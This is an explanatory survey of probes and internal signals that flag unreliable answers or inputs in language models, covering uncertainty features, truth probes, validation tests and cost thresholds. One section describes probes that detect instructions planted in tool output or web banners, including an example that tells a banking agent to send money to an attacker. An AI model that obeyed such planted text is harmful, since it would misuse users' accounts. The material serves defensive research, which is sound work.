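In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested both lenses on six open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The models first answered questions from TriviaQA without documents. For each layer, the researchers calculated the entropy of the lens probabilities, the rank and negative log-probability of the token the model eventually chose, and whether that token was among the most probable ones. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict from these features whether the answer was right. They also trained random forests directly on the hidden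 state of the first answer token.

For comparison, each model was asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, either before or after it answered. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Logit-lens features | Hidden state, best layer | Confidence stated before answering | Confidence stated after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.790 | 0.647 | 0.591 | 0.783 |
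| Llama 2 13B | 0.847 | 0.631 | 0.582 | 0.512 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.835 | 0.647 | 0.542 | 0.537 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.747 | 0.616 | 0.742 | 0.592 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.826 | 0.774 | 0.653 | 0.736 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.812 | 0.735 | 0.631 | 0.687 |

The logit-lens features had the highest AUROC for every model, but for Llama 3 and Gemma 2 one form of stated confidence was almost as good. Their advantage was clearer on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, where the logit-lens features scored 0.71 to 0.94 and stated confidence never exceeded 0.63. The tuned lens, available only for the three Llama models, did not improve results.

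In work by Liu, Jain and colleagues, classifiers trained on hidden states predicted whether answers were correct with an average accuracy of 74 percent, compared with 63 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. The paper describes hidden states as nearly as good as the lens features. That fits the accuracies better than the AUROCs, which for most models on TriviaQA are much lower with hidden states than with lens features.

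Part of the lens's success comes from ordinary output confidence. The most important features were the entropy and negative log-probability at the last layer, both of which can be calculated from the output. But in all six models, classifiers using only the earlier layers had a higher AUROC than those using only the last layer, so the intermediate layers contain additional information about correctness.

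### Correct, altered and irrelevant documents

The researchers then gave the models correct, altered and irrelevant documents. The correct documents were texts from TriviaQA that contained the answer, and GPT-4o shortened any that were longer than 500 tokens. For the altered versions, GPT-4o replaced every mention of the answer with a plausible wrong one and left the rest unchanged. The irrelevant documents came from questions on other subjects. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

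| Model | No document | Correct | Altered | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 70.8 | 88.8 | 35.8 | 57.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1 | 83.3 | 34.0 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.1 | 84.5 | 31.4 | 46.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.9 | 90.6 | 40.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.8 | 85.6 | 33.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 43.5 | 81.5 | 30.1 | 29.3 |

Even irrelevant documents made every model worse, and they hurt the smallest model as much as altered ones did.

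To compare documents, the researchers calculated a score from the model's internals:

score = use of the document − λ × use of memory.

The first term measures how similar the last hidden state of each answer token is to the average of the document tokens that received the most attention. The second measures how much the model's feedforward layers, which help store facts from training, change the logit-lens probabilities. The constant λ puts the two terms on the same scale. Calculating the score doesn't require the correct answer, so a system could do it while it is running.

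A second score measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer with each document. Because this requires knowing the correct answer, the score is useful as a reference in research but not as a warning signal. The table shows how often each measure was higher with the correct document than with the other one, averaged over four models.

| Comparison | Stated confidence, before answering | Stated confidence, after answering | Score from internals | Probability of the correct answer |
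|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct against altered | 21.4% | 19.9% | 79.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct against irrelevant | 78.6% | 65.9% | 84.3% | 76.6% |

Ties could explain why the success rate for stated confidence was only 20 percent, far below chance. The researchers counted a success only if the value was strictly higher for the correct document. Stated confidence is a whole number, so a model can easily give 95 for both documents, which counts as a failure. The internal score has many decimal places and hardly ever ties. If 60 percent of the confidence pairs were tied and the rest split evenly, the success rate would be 20 percent even if confidence had no relation to the document.

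The paper gives no tie rate. In the best case for stated confidence, every failure was a tie. Counting each tie as half a success, as AUROC does, would then raise stated confidence to about 60 percent on altered documents, still well below the internal score's 79 percent. The internal score also stays ahead in each of the four models. On irrelevant documents, the same adjustment could raise confidence stated before answering from 79 to as much as 89 percent, so the internal score may have no advantage there.

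### Does the score measure truth or use?

The formula compares how much the model draws on the document with how much it draws on memory. It does not measure whether the document is true. The score was usually lower for an altered document, perhaps because correct documents usually agree with what the model learned in training and altered ones often contradict it.

Suppose a model learned the name of a city's mayor before an election, and a correct passage names the successor. If the score measures agreement with memory, this passage will lower it just as an altered one does. An altered passage about an obscure village, however, may not lower the score, because it may not contradict anything the model has learned. The experiment did not test either case separately. Irrelevant documents also lowered the score, although every sentence in them may have been true.

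The score doesn't simply measure reliance on the document either. Across the four models, accuracy averaged 58 percent without documents and 33 percent with altered ones, so the models must often have followed the altered documents. Yet the score, which is meant to rise with reliance, was usually lower for altered documents. To find out what a low score means, researchers would have to compare cases in which a model repeated the altered answer with cases in which it didn't.

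Comparing documents in pairs also makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Suppose one question has scores of 0.30 with the correct document and 0.28 with the altered one, and another has 0.20 and 0.18. The correct document scores higher both times, but no single threshold separates correct documents from altered ones. A deployed system normally has only one version of a document, so it needs a threshold that works across questions.

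The AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 were measured on answers generated without documents, so they don't fill this gap. A classifier that detects when a model remembers a fact poorly may fail when a false passage gives the model a definite answer.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ordinary probes start with a property chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for recurring patterns without labels. It is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

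h ≈ b + Σ_j a_j d_j.

Each d_j is a direction, and the number a_j, called a feature, measures how strongly that direction is present. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the number of nonzero features. With only a few features active at a time, researchers can often describe what activates each one.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method to look for signs that a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they left out the rest.

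For each feature, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names. A feature active on 80 percent of unknown names and 5 percent of known ones would have a separation score of 0.75. To find general features, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four kinds of name. The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", while another was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine". On the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the features for unknown names were active more often and those for known names less often.

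The researchers then changed the features to see whether the model's behaviour would change too. They worked with the chat version of Gemma 2, which sometimes declines questions for lack of information, and added a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state:

h_new = h + α d.

On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller model decline almost every time. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model originally declined a question about an invented player, Wilson Brown, but made up an answer with the "known" direction added.

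These additions were about twice as large as the hidden state itself, so they could have disrupted the model in ways unrelated to recognition. Ferrando and colleagues therefore added random features at the same strength for comparison. They also edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. This result is stronger evidence that the model normally uses the direction, because the edit removes a signal instead of adding a very large one. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

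The mechanism partly involves attention heads that copy facts about a name to the position where the model writes its answer. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention even when the name was known. Asking the models directly whether a name was known was much less informative, because they tended to answer "yes" for unknown names too.

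Another feature predicted wrong answers among the questions that a small Gemma chat model attempted. It was active on sentences about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as one about a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Its value just before the model began its answer was enough alone to separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73.

A feature that activates on unknown names could flag an unfamiliar input, such as a misspelled name in a medical file. It would do little to detect the false passage about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, because the bridge is well known and only the year is wrong. It could also cause false alarms when an accurate document describes a person who was not in the model's training data, since the model can answer correctly from the document.

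### A default of declining to answer

Researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 by following how features influenced one another from the question to the answer. Being in a conversation with an assistant was enough to activate features for being unable to answer, so the model declined by default. Features for familiar names or known answers suppressed those features. When asked about Michael Jordan's sport, the model answered because recognition switched off the default.

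*Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, from IBM, describes the opposite case, in which Claude declined to answer a question about a man called Michael Batkin until the researchers injected an artificial signal of familiarity.

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When the Anthropic researchers asked for a paper by a particular author, the model invented one. They found some evidence that familiarity with the author's name had suppressed the default, even though the model could not name a real paper. A familiarity signal can therefore wrongly suggest that an answer is reliable when a warning would be most useful. The researchers leave open whether such features reflect deeper self-knowledge or only a plausible guess about which names the model can say something about.

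These studies go further than most work on probes because they change the hidden states and observe the effect. But they only explain when a model declines to answer from memory, and neither experiment gave the model a false document about a familiar name.

### Predicting disagreement without sampling

Semantic entropy requires several answers to every question, which takes a lot of compute. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict it from a single run. For each training question, they recorded the hidden state of one answer, then sampled ten more answers and calculated their semantic entropy. They split the entropies into high and low groups at the value that minimized variation within the groups, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state. Training the probe requires no correct answers, because the labels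 come from the model's own samples.

The probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They did almost as well when applied to the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The top results need some caution. On a biomedical collection, probes on Llama 2 7B scored very high even in its early layers, probably because they could succeed just by recognising yes-or-no questions, which allow fewer different answers.

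Kossen and colleagues also tested whether the entropy probes could detect wrong answers, and compared them with probes trained directly on right and wrong answers. The two types performed similarly on familiar kinds of question. On a collection left out of training, the entropy probes' AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model and answer length. The researchers suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from hidden states because it is a property of the model itself, whereas a probe for correctness may learn clues that apply only to its training questions. Drawing ten answers still detected errors better than any of the probes.

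In one experiment, they gave Llama 2 7B trivia questions along with documents that contained the correct answers. Adding the documents raised accuracy from 26 to 78 percent and lowered average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which had been around 0.9 for most questions, also fell, even though the probe had been trained without documents. This is good evidence that the probe tracks semantic entropy.

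A probe's accuracy at predicting semantic entropy is a weakness when a document is false. If every sampled answer repeats the document's error, semantic entropy is low, so a perfect probe would predict low uncertainty too. A probe that flagged the error would have to be detecting something other than semantic entropy.

### True, false and neither

Other researchers train probes on true and false statements instead of answers. Such a probe might be applied to each sentence of a retrieved passage. But *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) criticises three assumptions behind most of these probes.

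- Many probes treat truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one direction. They must then call a statement true or false even if the model learned nothing about it.
- The training labels record what people know, which may differ from what the model learned. A map shows that Bissau is not in Congo, but the model may never have encountered Bissau.
- Probes usually read only the last token, often a full stop, although the relevant information may appear earlier in the sentence.

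The method classifies statements as true, false or neither. It starts with all the tokens in a statement and looks for the few that best indicate a given class, such as false. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", only "Latvia" can determine whether the statement is true, so training ignores signals from the words before it. A separate linear probe learns to recognise each class, and a softmax turns the probes' scores into probabilities.

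Instead of always choosing one class, the method can return a set of possible classes. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to make these sets just large enough that

P(correct class is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.1, the prediction sets contain the correct class at least 90 percent of the time. A set with two classes signals uncertainty, and an empty set means the statement is too unusual for any class. The guarantee requires new statements to statistically resemble the labelled examples, so a distribution shift can break it. It also holds only on average, so the rate for a particular kind of statement can be lower than 90 percent.

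Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Common probes did not find a reliable direction that carried over to other data, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model directly. The models did not represent truth and falsehood symmetrically, and they had a separate signal for "neither".

Their examples of "neither" use invented names, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate, so the third signal may overlap with the features for unknown names that Ferrando and colleagues found. Testing statements about real but obscure places, or about events after the end of training, would help distinguish an unfamiliar name from a missing fact.

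A third class would still be useful for documents. If a passage says that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1934, a good probe should return "false" when the model learned the correct year. For an obscure bridge it should return "neither", so the user knows that the model can't check the passage. A two-way probe would have to choose true or false anyway. But if the model learned a wrong year in training, the probe may mark a correct passage as false, because it compares the text with what the model learned, as the score in *LLM Microscope* does.

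### How many examples a probe needs

Bad inputs are often rare. A hospital may have thousands of normal recordings but only three of a particular electrode fault. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this situation with language models. Their probes were meant to detect spam emails, using the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B, and dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each probe on 1 to 10 examples of spam or dishonesty, together with either the same number of ordinary examples or all the ordinary examples they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

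On average, using all the ordinary examples raised the AUROC of the five best types of probe by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the share of bad cases detected rose by 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 bad examples, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared. The engineers in the hospital should therefore keep their thousands of sound recordings instead of discarding most of them to balance the data.

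Adding a modest number of spam emails written by GPT-4o mini also improved the probes, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Increasing the number of artificial emails tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, perhaps because they began to learn the style of the artificial text. Larger Qwen 3 models tended to need fewer real examples, although the trend was uneven.

Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, so a few examples may not be enough for subtler properties. A false date in a fluent passage is probably harder to detect, since nothing in the wording marks it as false. The advantage of training on many ordinary emails also didn't fully carry over to text messages, where spam probes trained on all the ordinary emails instead of a few detected a share of spam 3 points lower at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

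## Testing that a signal responds to the unreliable input

A probe that separates true passages from false ones may be responding to another difference between the two groups, such as length. A high AUROC doesn't rule this out, because the test data usually has the same difference. Engineers can run a series of tests that each rule out one alternative explanation.

| Test | What a pass rules out |
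|---|---|
| Increase the damage in steps | The signal misses some levels of damage or moves the wrong way |
| Leave whole kinds of fault out of training | The signal works only for faults it was designed on |
| Compare with a classifier that never sees the network | Length, position or keywords explain the result |
| Train the same kind of probe on random labels | The probe could have memorised almost anything |
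| Add matched controls | The signal responds to the setting or format of the bad input |
| Replace the suspect input | The signal ignores whether the input affects the answer |
| Reword the prompt and vary the answer | The signal follows the wording, or ignores the answer |
| Change the signal inside the network | The signal only accompanies the behaviour |

### Raising the damage in steps

Engineers start with inputs that the network answers correctly, damage them a little more at each step, and plot the signal next to the accuracy. They need both curves because a confidence signal need not fall if accuracy stays the same, although a signal of input quality should still respond to the damage.

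*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tests whether uncertainty signals respond to damaged images in two small models that answer questions about images. The test used 100 photographs of food and six kinds of damage at three levels. Qwen2-VL's accuracy stayed at or above 0.87 under five of the six kinds, including blur and heavy compression. In low light, it fell from 0.99 on clean photographs to 0.92 at the middle level and 0.22 at the darkest, where guessing among the four options would give 0.25. Between the clean and darkest photographs, stated confidence fell by only 0.029 and token probability by 0.057.

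At the middle level of darkness, token probability still separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.92, although the model made only about eight errors there. At the darkest level the AUROC was 0.62, within the margin of error of the 0.5 expected from guessing. A test that stopped at the middle level would have made token probability look dependable in low light. Similarly, the ECG weight that Palo and colleagues measured fell as noise increased to a moderate level and rose only when the noise was severe.

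*Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (Hao and Floresca, 2026) describes a test that goes from a clean medical image to a completely black one in 15 steps. The black image contains no evidence, so a model that still gives a diagnosis must be relying on the question or on which diagnoses are common. The test followed only cases that a model had first answered correctly and with low entropy, and only one of the three models, MedGemma, had enough of these. The model could also abstain.

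They then looked for the first step at which the share of confident right answers was no higher than the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. At that step, MedGemma still answered in 16 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the dataset and on whether the damage was noise or blur. Some of those answers may have been justified, because the step is based on the whole group of images and an individual image may still show enough to answer. Probes on the hidden states predicted, with an AUROC of 0.895 to 0.994, whether the model would answer or abstain. However, the probes' labels came from the model's own choices, so this doesn't establish that the hidden states reflect the loss of evidence.

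Some uncertainty signals rise as the input becomes more damaged. The network in *EviDep* (2026) estimates depression severity from several sources. As the damaged stretch of each source grew to 90 percent of its length, the average error and average estimated uncertainty both generally rose. Because these are averages, the uncertainty may still fall for some patients.

### Leaving out whole kinds of fault

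A signal can pass the stepwise test for one fault and fail it for another. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) measured how well entropy identifies scans in which a network has outlined a tumour badly. The AUROC was 0.992 for scans with altered contrast, 0.843 for scans with added noise and 0.293 for scans that were partly covered. In the partly covered scans, entropy tended to be lower when the network outlined the tumour badly than when it outlined it well.

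Engineers should test a signal that learns from examples on entire kinds of fault left out of its training data. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained probes to detect instructions that an attacker had planted in what a web-browsing agent reads. The instructions appeared in a banner on the screenshot, in the page's underlying text or in a tool's output. Probes trained on page text and tool output had an AUROC of 0.512 on banners, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe that detected malicious instructions in general should have done better, although the test contained only 20 banners.

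### Baselines and control tasks

A hidden state also contains information about the length, topic and wording of the text, and a probe can use any of it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example. If a test combines easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training ended, nearly all the right answers concern older facts. A probe meant to detect right answers could then succeed by detecting whether a question mentions 2025.

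The paper therefore adds obscure older questions that the model gets wrong. It also trains a baseline classifier on features of the question alone, such as its year, subject, length and keywords. A probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it outperforms this baseline.

Some probes pass such a test. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to predict a three-part label for the capabilities a request calls for, and tested them on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes got all three parts right for 60 percent of these requests, compared with 36 to 39 percent for three classifiers that saw only the text.

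A flexible probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the hidden state. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language network. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

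| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer is only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but criticises this design. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. This may make the task fairly trivial, unlike language, and best solved by a pure memoriser.

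More recent work adapts the control to one suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Copying works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels had an AUROC on average 0.284 higher than this control for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position. To test a probe for false documents, engineers could similarly give each website a random label and see whether the probe learns to recognise websites.

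Shuffling all the labels is a weaker check. When Li, Fan and Zhuang did this, their probe fitted the shuffled training data perfectly but scored 0.492 on the real test. That low score makes leakage between the training and test data less likely. But shuffling unlinks the labels from every property of the input, including any shortcut, so it can't show whether the original probe used one.

### Probes for planted instructions

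In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) combined a baseline with matched controls. They tested six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters in AgentDojo, a simulation in which agents work with banking, office, Slack and travel applications. The probes read the hidden state just before the agent acts and should raise an alarm if the agent has just read a planted instruction.

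In the standard data for such probes, the positive cases are the moments right after an agent reads planted text, and the negative cases are other moments in the same attacked conversations. The two groups therefore also differ in when they occur and in how much text the agent has just read.

To find out how much these differences matter, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers that are all available while an agent is running. Four describe the position in the conversation, and three are text lengths. The classifier's AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in applications in the training data and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones, nearly as high as the probes' 0.97 to 1.00. Position alone gave 0.80 to 0.86. A similar baseline by Li, Fan and Zhuang had reached 1.000 on planted text, but it used the difference in length between the attacked prompt and its clean version, which nobody would know in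 practice.

The matched controls keep the moment in the conversation the same and change only the planted text. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the file with the bill contains a formatted message that tells the agent to send money to the attacker. The researchers compared this attack with four other versions:

- The clean twin is the same moment in a conversation without the planted text.
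- The look-alike has the same formatting but contains a harmless notice, for example that a meeting has moved.
- The harmless instruction is an ordinary request to a human reader, such as to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- The plain-text attack contains the attacker's request without the formatting, so a probe should flag it.

They then added plain-text attacks to the training data as positive cases, and clean twins, look-alikes and other moments from clean conversations as negative ones. They also used a different classifier. To separate its effect from that of the new examples, they trained it once on the standard data. The table shows the median share of cases that each probe flagged across the six models, counting a case as flagged when the probability exceeded 0.5.

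| Probe | Applications | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions | Plain-text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Seen in training | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| New classifier, standard data | Seen in training | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% |
| New classifier, matched controls | Seen in training | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |
| Standard | New | 70% | 94% | 82% | 95% |
| New classifier, standard data | New | 39% | 81% | 58% | 89% |
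| New classifier, matched controls | New | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% |

In the applications seen in training, the matched controls removed most false alarms and barely reduced detection. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the probe with matched controls flagged only 58 percent of plain-text attacks, while the standard probe flagged 95 percent. Its scores were lower overall in new applications, which explains part of the lower detection rate. It still ranked plain-text attacks above their clean twins more often than the standard probe did (AUROC 0.85 versus 0.78).

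Each control mainly removed the shortcut it targeted. Adding only the clean twins to the training data cut false alarms on twins from 57 to 22 percent, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversations cut them only to 45 percent. Adding only the look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96 to 12 percent but left 37 percent of the twins flagged. The training look-alikes all had the same format, and the full probe still flagged 49 percent of harmless notices in two other attack formats, even in familiar applications.

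Detecting the formatted attacks may not require the hidden states. A simple classifier of the words in the latest tool output, trained on the same improved data, ranked attacks above their clean counterparts about as well as the probes did (an AUROC of 0.99 against 0.98 in familiar applications). But it flagged 85 percent of plain-text attacks, compared with 96 percent for the probes. AgentDojo also reuses attacker accounts, so the probes and the word classifier may both have partly learned to recognise those accounts. The study did not test attackers who try to evade the probes.

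Li, Fan and Zhuang used similar controls for their banners. Their probe separated attacked screens from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. When they compared the real banners with banners of scrambled letters in the same place, font and colour, the AUROC was 0.489. It was 0.718 against harmless instructions and 0.990 against coloured rectangles without text. These figures are rough because there were only 20 cases of each type, but the original score clearly depended a lot on whether the banner contained any text.

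Exactly matched pairs of inputs aren't always available. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studies probes meant to show whether a model recognises a test. It matches the distribution of text lengths in the two groups and includes each format under both labels, so neither length nor format alone predicts the label.

### Replacing the suspect input

Engineers can measure whether an agent's output depends on a suspect input by replacing that input and comparing the outputs. Even a perfect detector of planted text would not measure this dependence. In Kale and Vishwanath's study, agents facing the formatted attack carried out the attacker's task in only 9 to 30 percent of conversations, so such a detector would mostly flag text that the agent did not obey.

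Suppose researchers ask a model 100 questions, each with a document that contains a false claim. They then correct the claim in each document, changing nothing else, and 60 of the answers change. Signal A flags all 100 false documents, while signal B flags 50.

| | Flags among the 60 changed answers | Flags among the 40 unchanged answers | Share of flags on changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 60 | 40 | 60% |
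| Signal B | 45 | 5 | 90% |

Signal A flags every false document, including 40 that did not affect the answer. It can't distinguish affected answers from unaffected ones, so its AUROC for dependence is 0.5. Signal B misses half the false documents and would look much worse in an ordinary test. But it detects dependence far better, because it flags 75 percent of the affected answers and only 12.5 percent of the others.

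Signal B might also flag any document that influences the answer, whether the document is true or false. Engineers therefore also need true documents in the test, some that change the answer and some that don't. Without them, a signal could pass the test even if it raises an alarm whenever retrieval works as intended.

Answers can also change by chance. If 10 of the 100 answers change when engineers repeat the same prompt, some of the 60 changes may have nothing to do with the document. Engineers can measure how often this happens by repeating every prompt, or prevent it by having the model always choose the most probable token. Replacing a document isolates the effect of its content better than deleting it, because deletion also changes the input's length and structure.

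A model's confidence can depend on an input even when its answer doesn't. For *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote 155 groups of four physics problems. The problems in each group differ in one detail, which an algebra program proves can't affect the answer. For example, an object with a mass of 2 kg and a speed of 6 m/s has a kinetic energy of 36 joules, whatever the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the right answer for all four floor areas, but the probability it assigned to that answer was 2.8 times as high for 10 square metres as for 80.

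A group counted as sensitive if the probability of the right answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65 (0.5 in natural logarithm) between the first version and any other. In the main test, 50 percent of the 140 groups were sensitive for Qwen and 23 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The largest drops occurred when the irrelevant number almost matched the answer. For example, one problem whose answer was 6.928 included a torque of 6.9 newton-metres in an unconnected system.

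A probe on Qwen's hidden states predicted which groups were sensitive, with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier that saw only the words of the problem reached 0.651, and one that used the entropy of the model's next token reached 0.727. Mishra and colleagues resampled the groups 10,000 times and scored the probe and the entropy classifier on the same sample each time. The 95 percent interval for the difference in AUROC ran from −0.074 to +0.141, so the hidden states may add nothing to what engineers can read from the output.

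On 15 groups written after its training, the probe's AUROC was 0.820 for two types of problem combined, but only 0.667 within one type and 0.688 within the other. The combined figure was higher because the probe gave one type higher scores than the other, which did not help it rank problems of the same type.

### Whether confidence survives rewording

A good confidence signal should not depend on how a prompt happens to be worded, but it should take account of what the answer means. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested this with ten signals on 11 language models. They measured three properties:

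- Robustness means that confidence stays the same when only the wording of the instruction changes. They used ten wordings and compared those that led to equivalent answers.
- Stability means that answers with the same meaning get the same confidence. They drew ten answers to each question.
- Sensitivity is how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones.

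Robustness and stability are each 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence for each question. A robustness of 0.99 means that rewording changed the confidence by about one percentage point. The table gives averages over the models for SciQ, a collection of science questions.

| Signal | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
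| Token probability | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |

Stated confidence barely changes under rewording, but it also barely changes when the model gives a different answer. The probe at the end of the question can't respond to the answer because it reads the hidden state before the model writes one.

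Ordinary measures can miss this weakness. Xia and colleagues simulated a signal that accurately reflects how difficult each question is but doesn't depend on the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but a sensitivity of zero. A high sensitivity doesn't guarantee quality either, because it doesn't show whether the confidence moves in the right direction. In the same simulation, a signal that randomly output 0 or 1 had a sensitivity of 0.18, slightly above that of token probability in the table. Its stability of 0.72 revealed the problem, so engineers have to read the two measures together.

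None of the three measures requires the correct answers. Xia and colleagues varied instructions and answers, but engineers could vary documents in the same way. If they rephrase a document that wrongly says the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1934, but keep the year, a signal that the document is false should stay the same. The signal should fall if they change only the year to 1932, which is correct.

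### Changing the signal inside the network

A signal can pass all the tests described so far even if it is only a by-product of the model's calculations. It may still be a useful warning, but it doesn't explain the model's behaviour. To test whether a signal causes the behaviour, researchers change the signal and check whether the behaviour changes too, as Ferrando and colleagues did with the features for unknown names.

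Mishra and colleagues first switched off four attention heads in one layer of Qwen on 20 strongly sensitive groups and measured

recovery = (confidence drop before − confidence drop after) / confidence drop before.

A recovery of 1 means that the irrelevant detail no longer lowers the model's confidence. The average was 1.87, so the intervention made the model more confident with the distracting version than with the original. Capping each group's recovery at 1 gives an average of 0.97. One of the four heads produced almost all of the effect.

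For comparison, random changes of the same size gave a recovery of 0.02, and the same intervention in a different layer gave 0.37. Copying in values from a problem that contained a distracting detail but was not sensitive gave 0.59, which suggests that about a third of the effect doesn't come from sensitivity. Accuracy on 40 other groups barely changed (0.700 before and 0.713 after), so the intervention had not simply damaged the model.

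Adding the direction that the probe reads had a weaker effect. It made insensitive groups more sensitive, but even at twice the probe's normal scale, only 37 percent crossed the threshold. The direction therefore contributes to the behaviour but does not fully produce it. In Llama and in a larger reasoning model from DeepSeek, switching off heads had no reliable effect at the places the researchers tested.

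## Setting a threshold and using the signal

A signal is useful only once engineers choose the value at which the system acts on it. The system may then withhold its answer, pass the case to a person or run a further check. The best threshold depends on the quality of the signal and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose the signal is a calibrated probability p that the heart network's answer is wrong. A missed error costs M, a doctor's review costs R, and flagging a right answer costs a further F, for example because treatment starts later. If the review always corrects an error, the expected costs are

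using the answer: p × M

flagging the answer: R + (1 − p) × F.

Flagging is cheaper when

p > (R + F) / (M + F).

With M = 100, R = 4 and F = 1, the threshold is about 0.05, so a doctor should review every answer with confidence below 0.95. If a missed error costs 1,000 instead, the threshold falls to 0.005.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they catch only a share r of the errors, r × M replaces M in the threshold formula. With M = 100 and r = 0.5, the threshold rises to about 0.10, because each review prevents less harm.

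Many signals aren't probabilities. For these, engineers can set the threshold using labelled examples that resemble the inputs the network receives in use. They can lower the threshold in small steps, so that more answers are flagged each time. With the first set of costs, they should stop when fewer than about 5 percent of the newly flagged answers are wrong.

### When bad inputs are rare

If a share π of inputs is bad, and the signal flags a share d of the bad inputs and a share f of the good ones, then

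share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The table applies this to 10,000 inputs, using a signal that catches 95 percent of bad inputs and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones. The costs are M = 100, R = 4 and F = 1. For simplicity, we assume that every bad input leads to a wrong answer and every good input to a right one.

| Share of bad inputs | Right alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Cost without the signal | Cost with the signal |
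|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% | 100,000 | 11,050 |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% | 10,000 | 3,355 |
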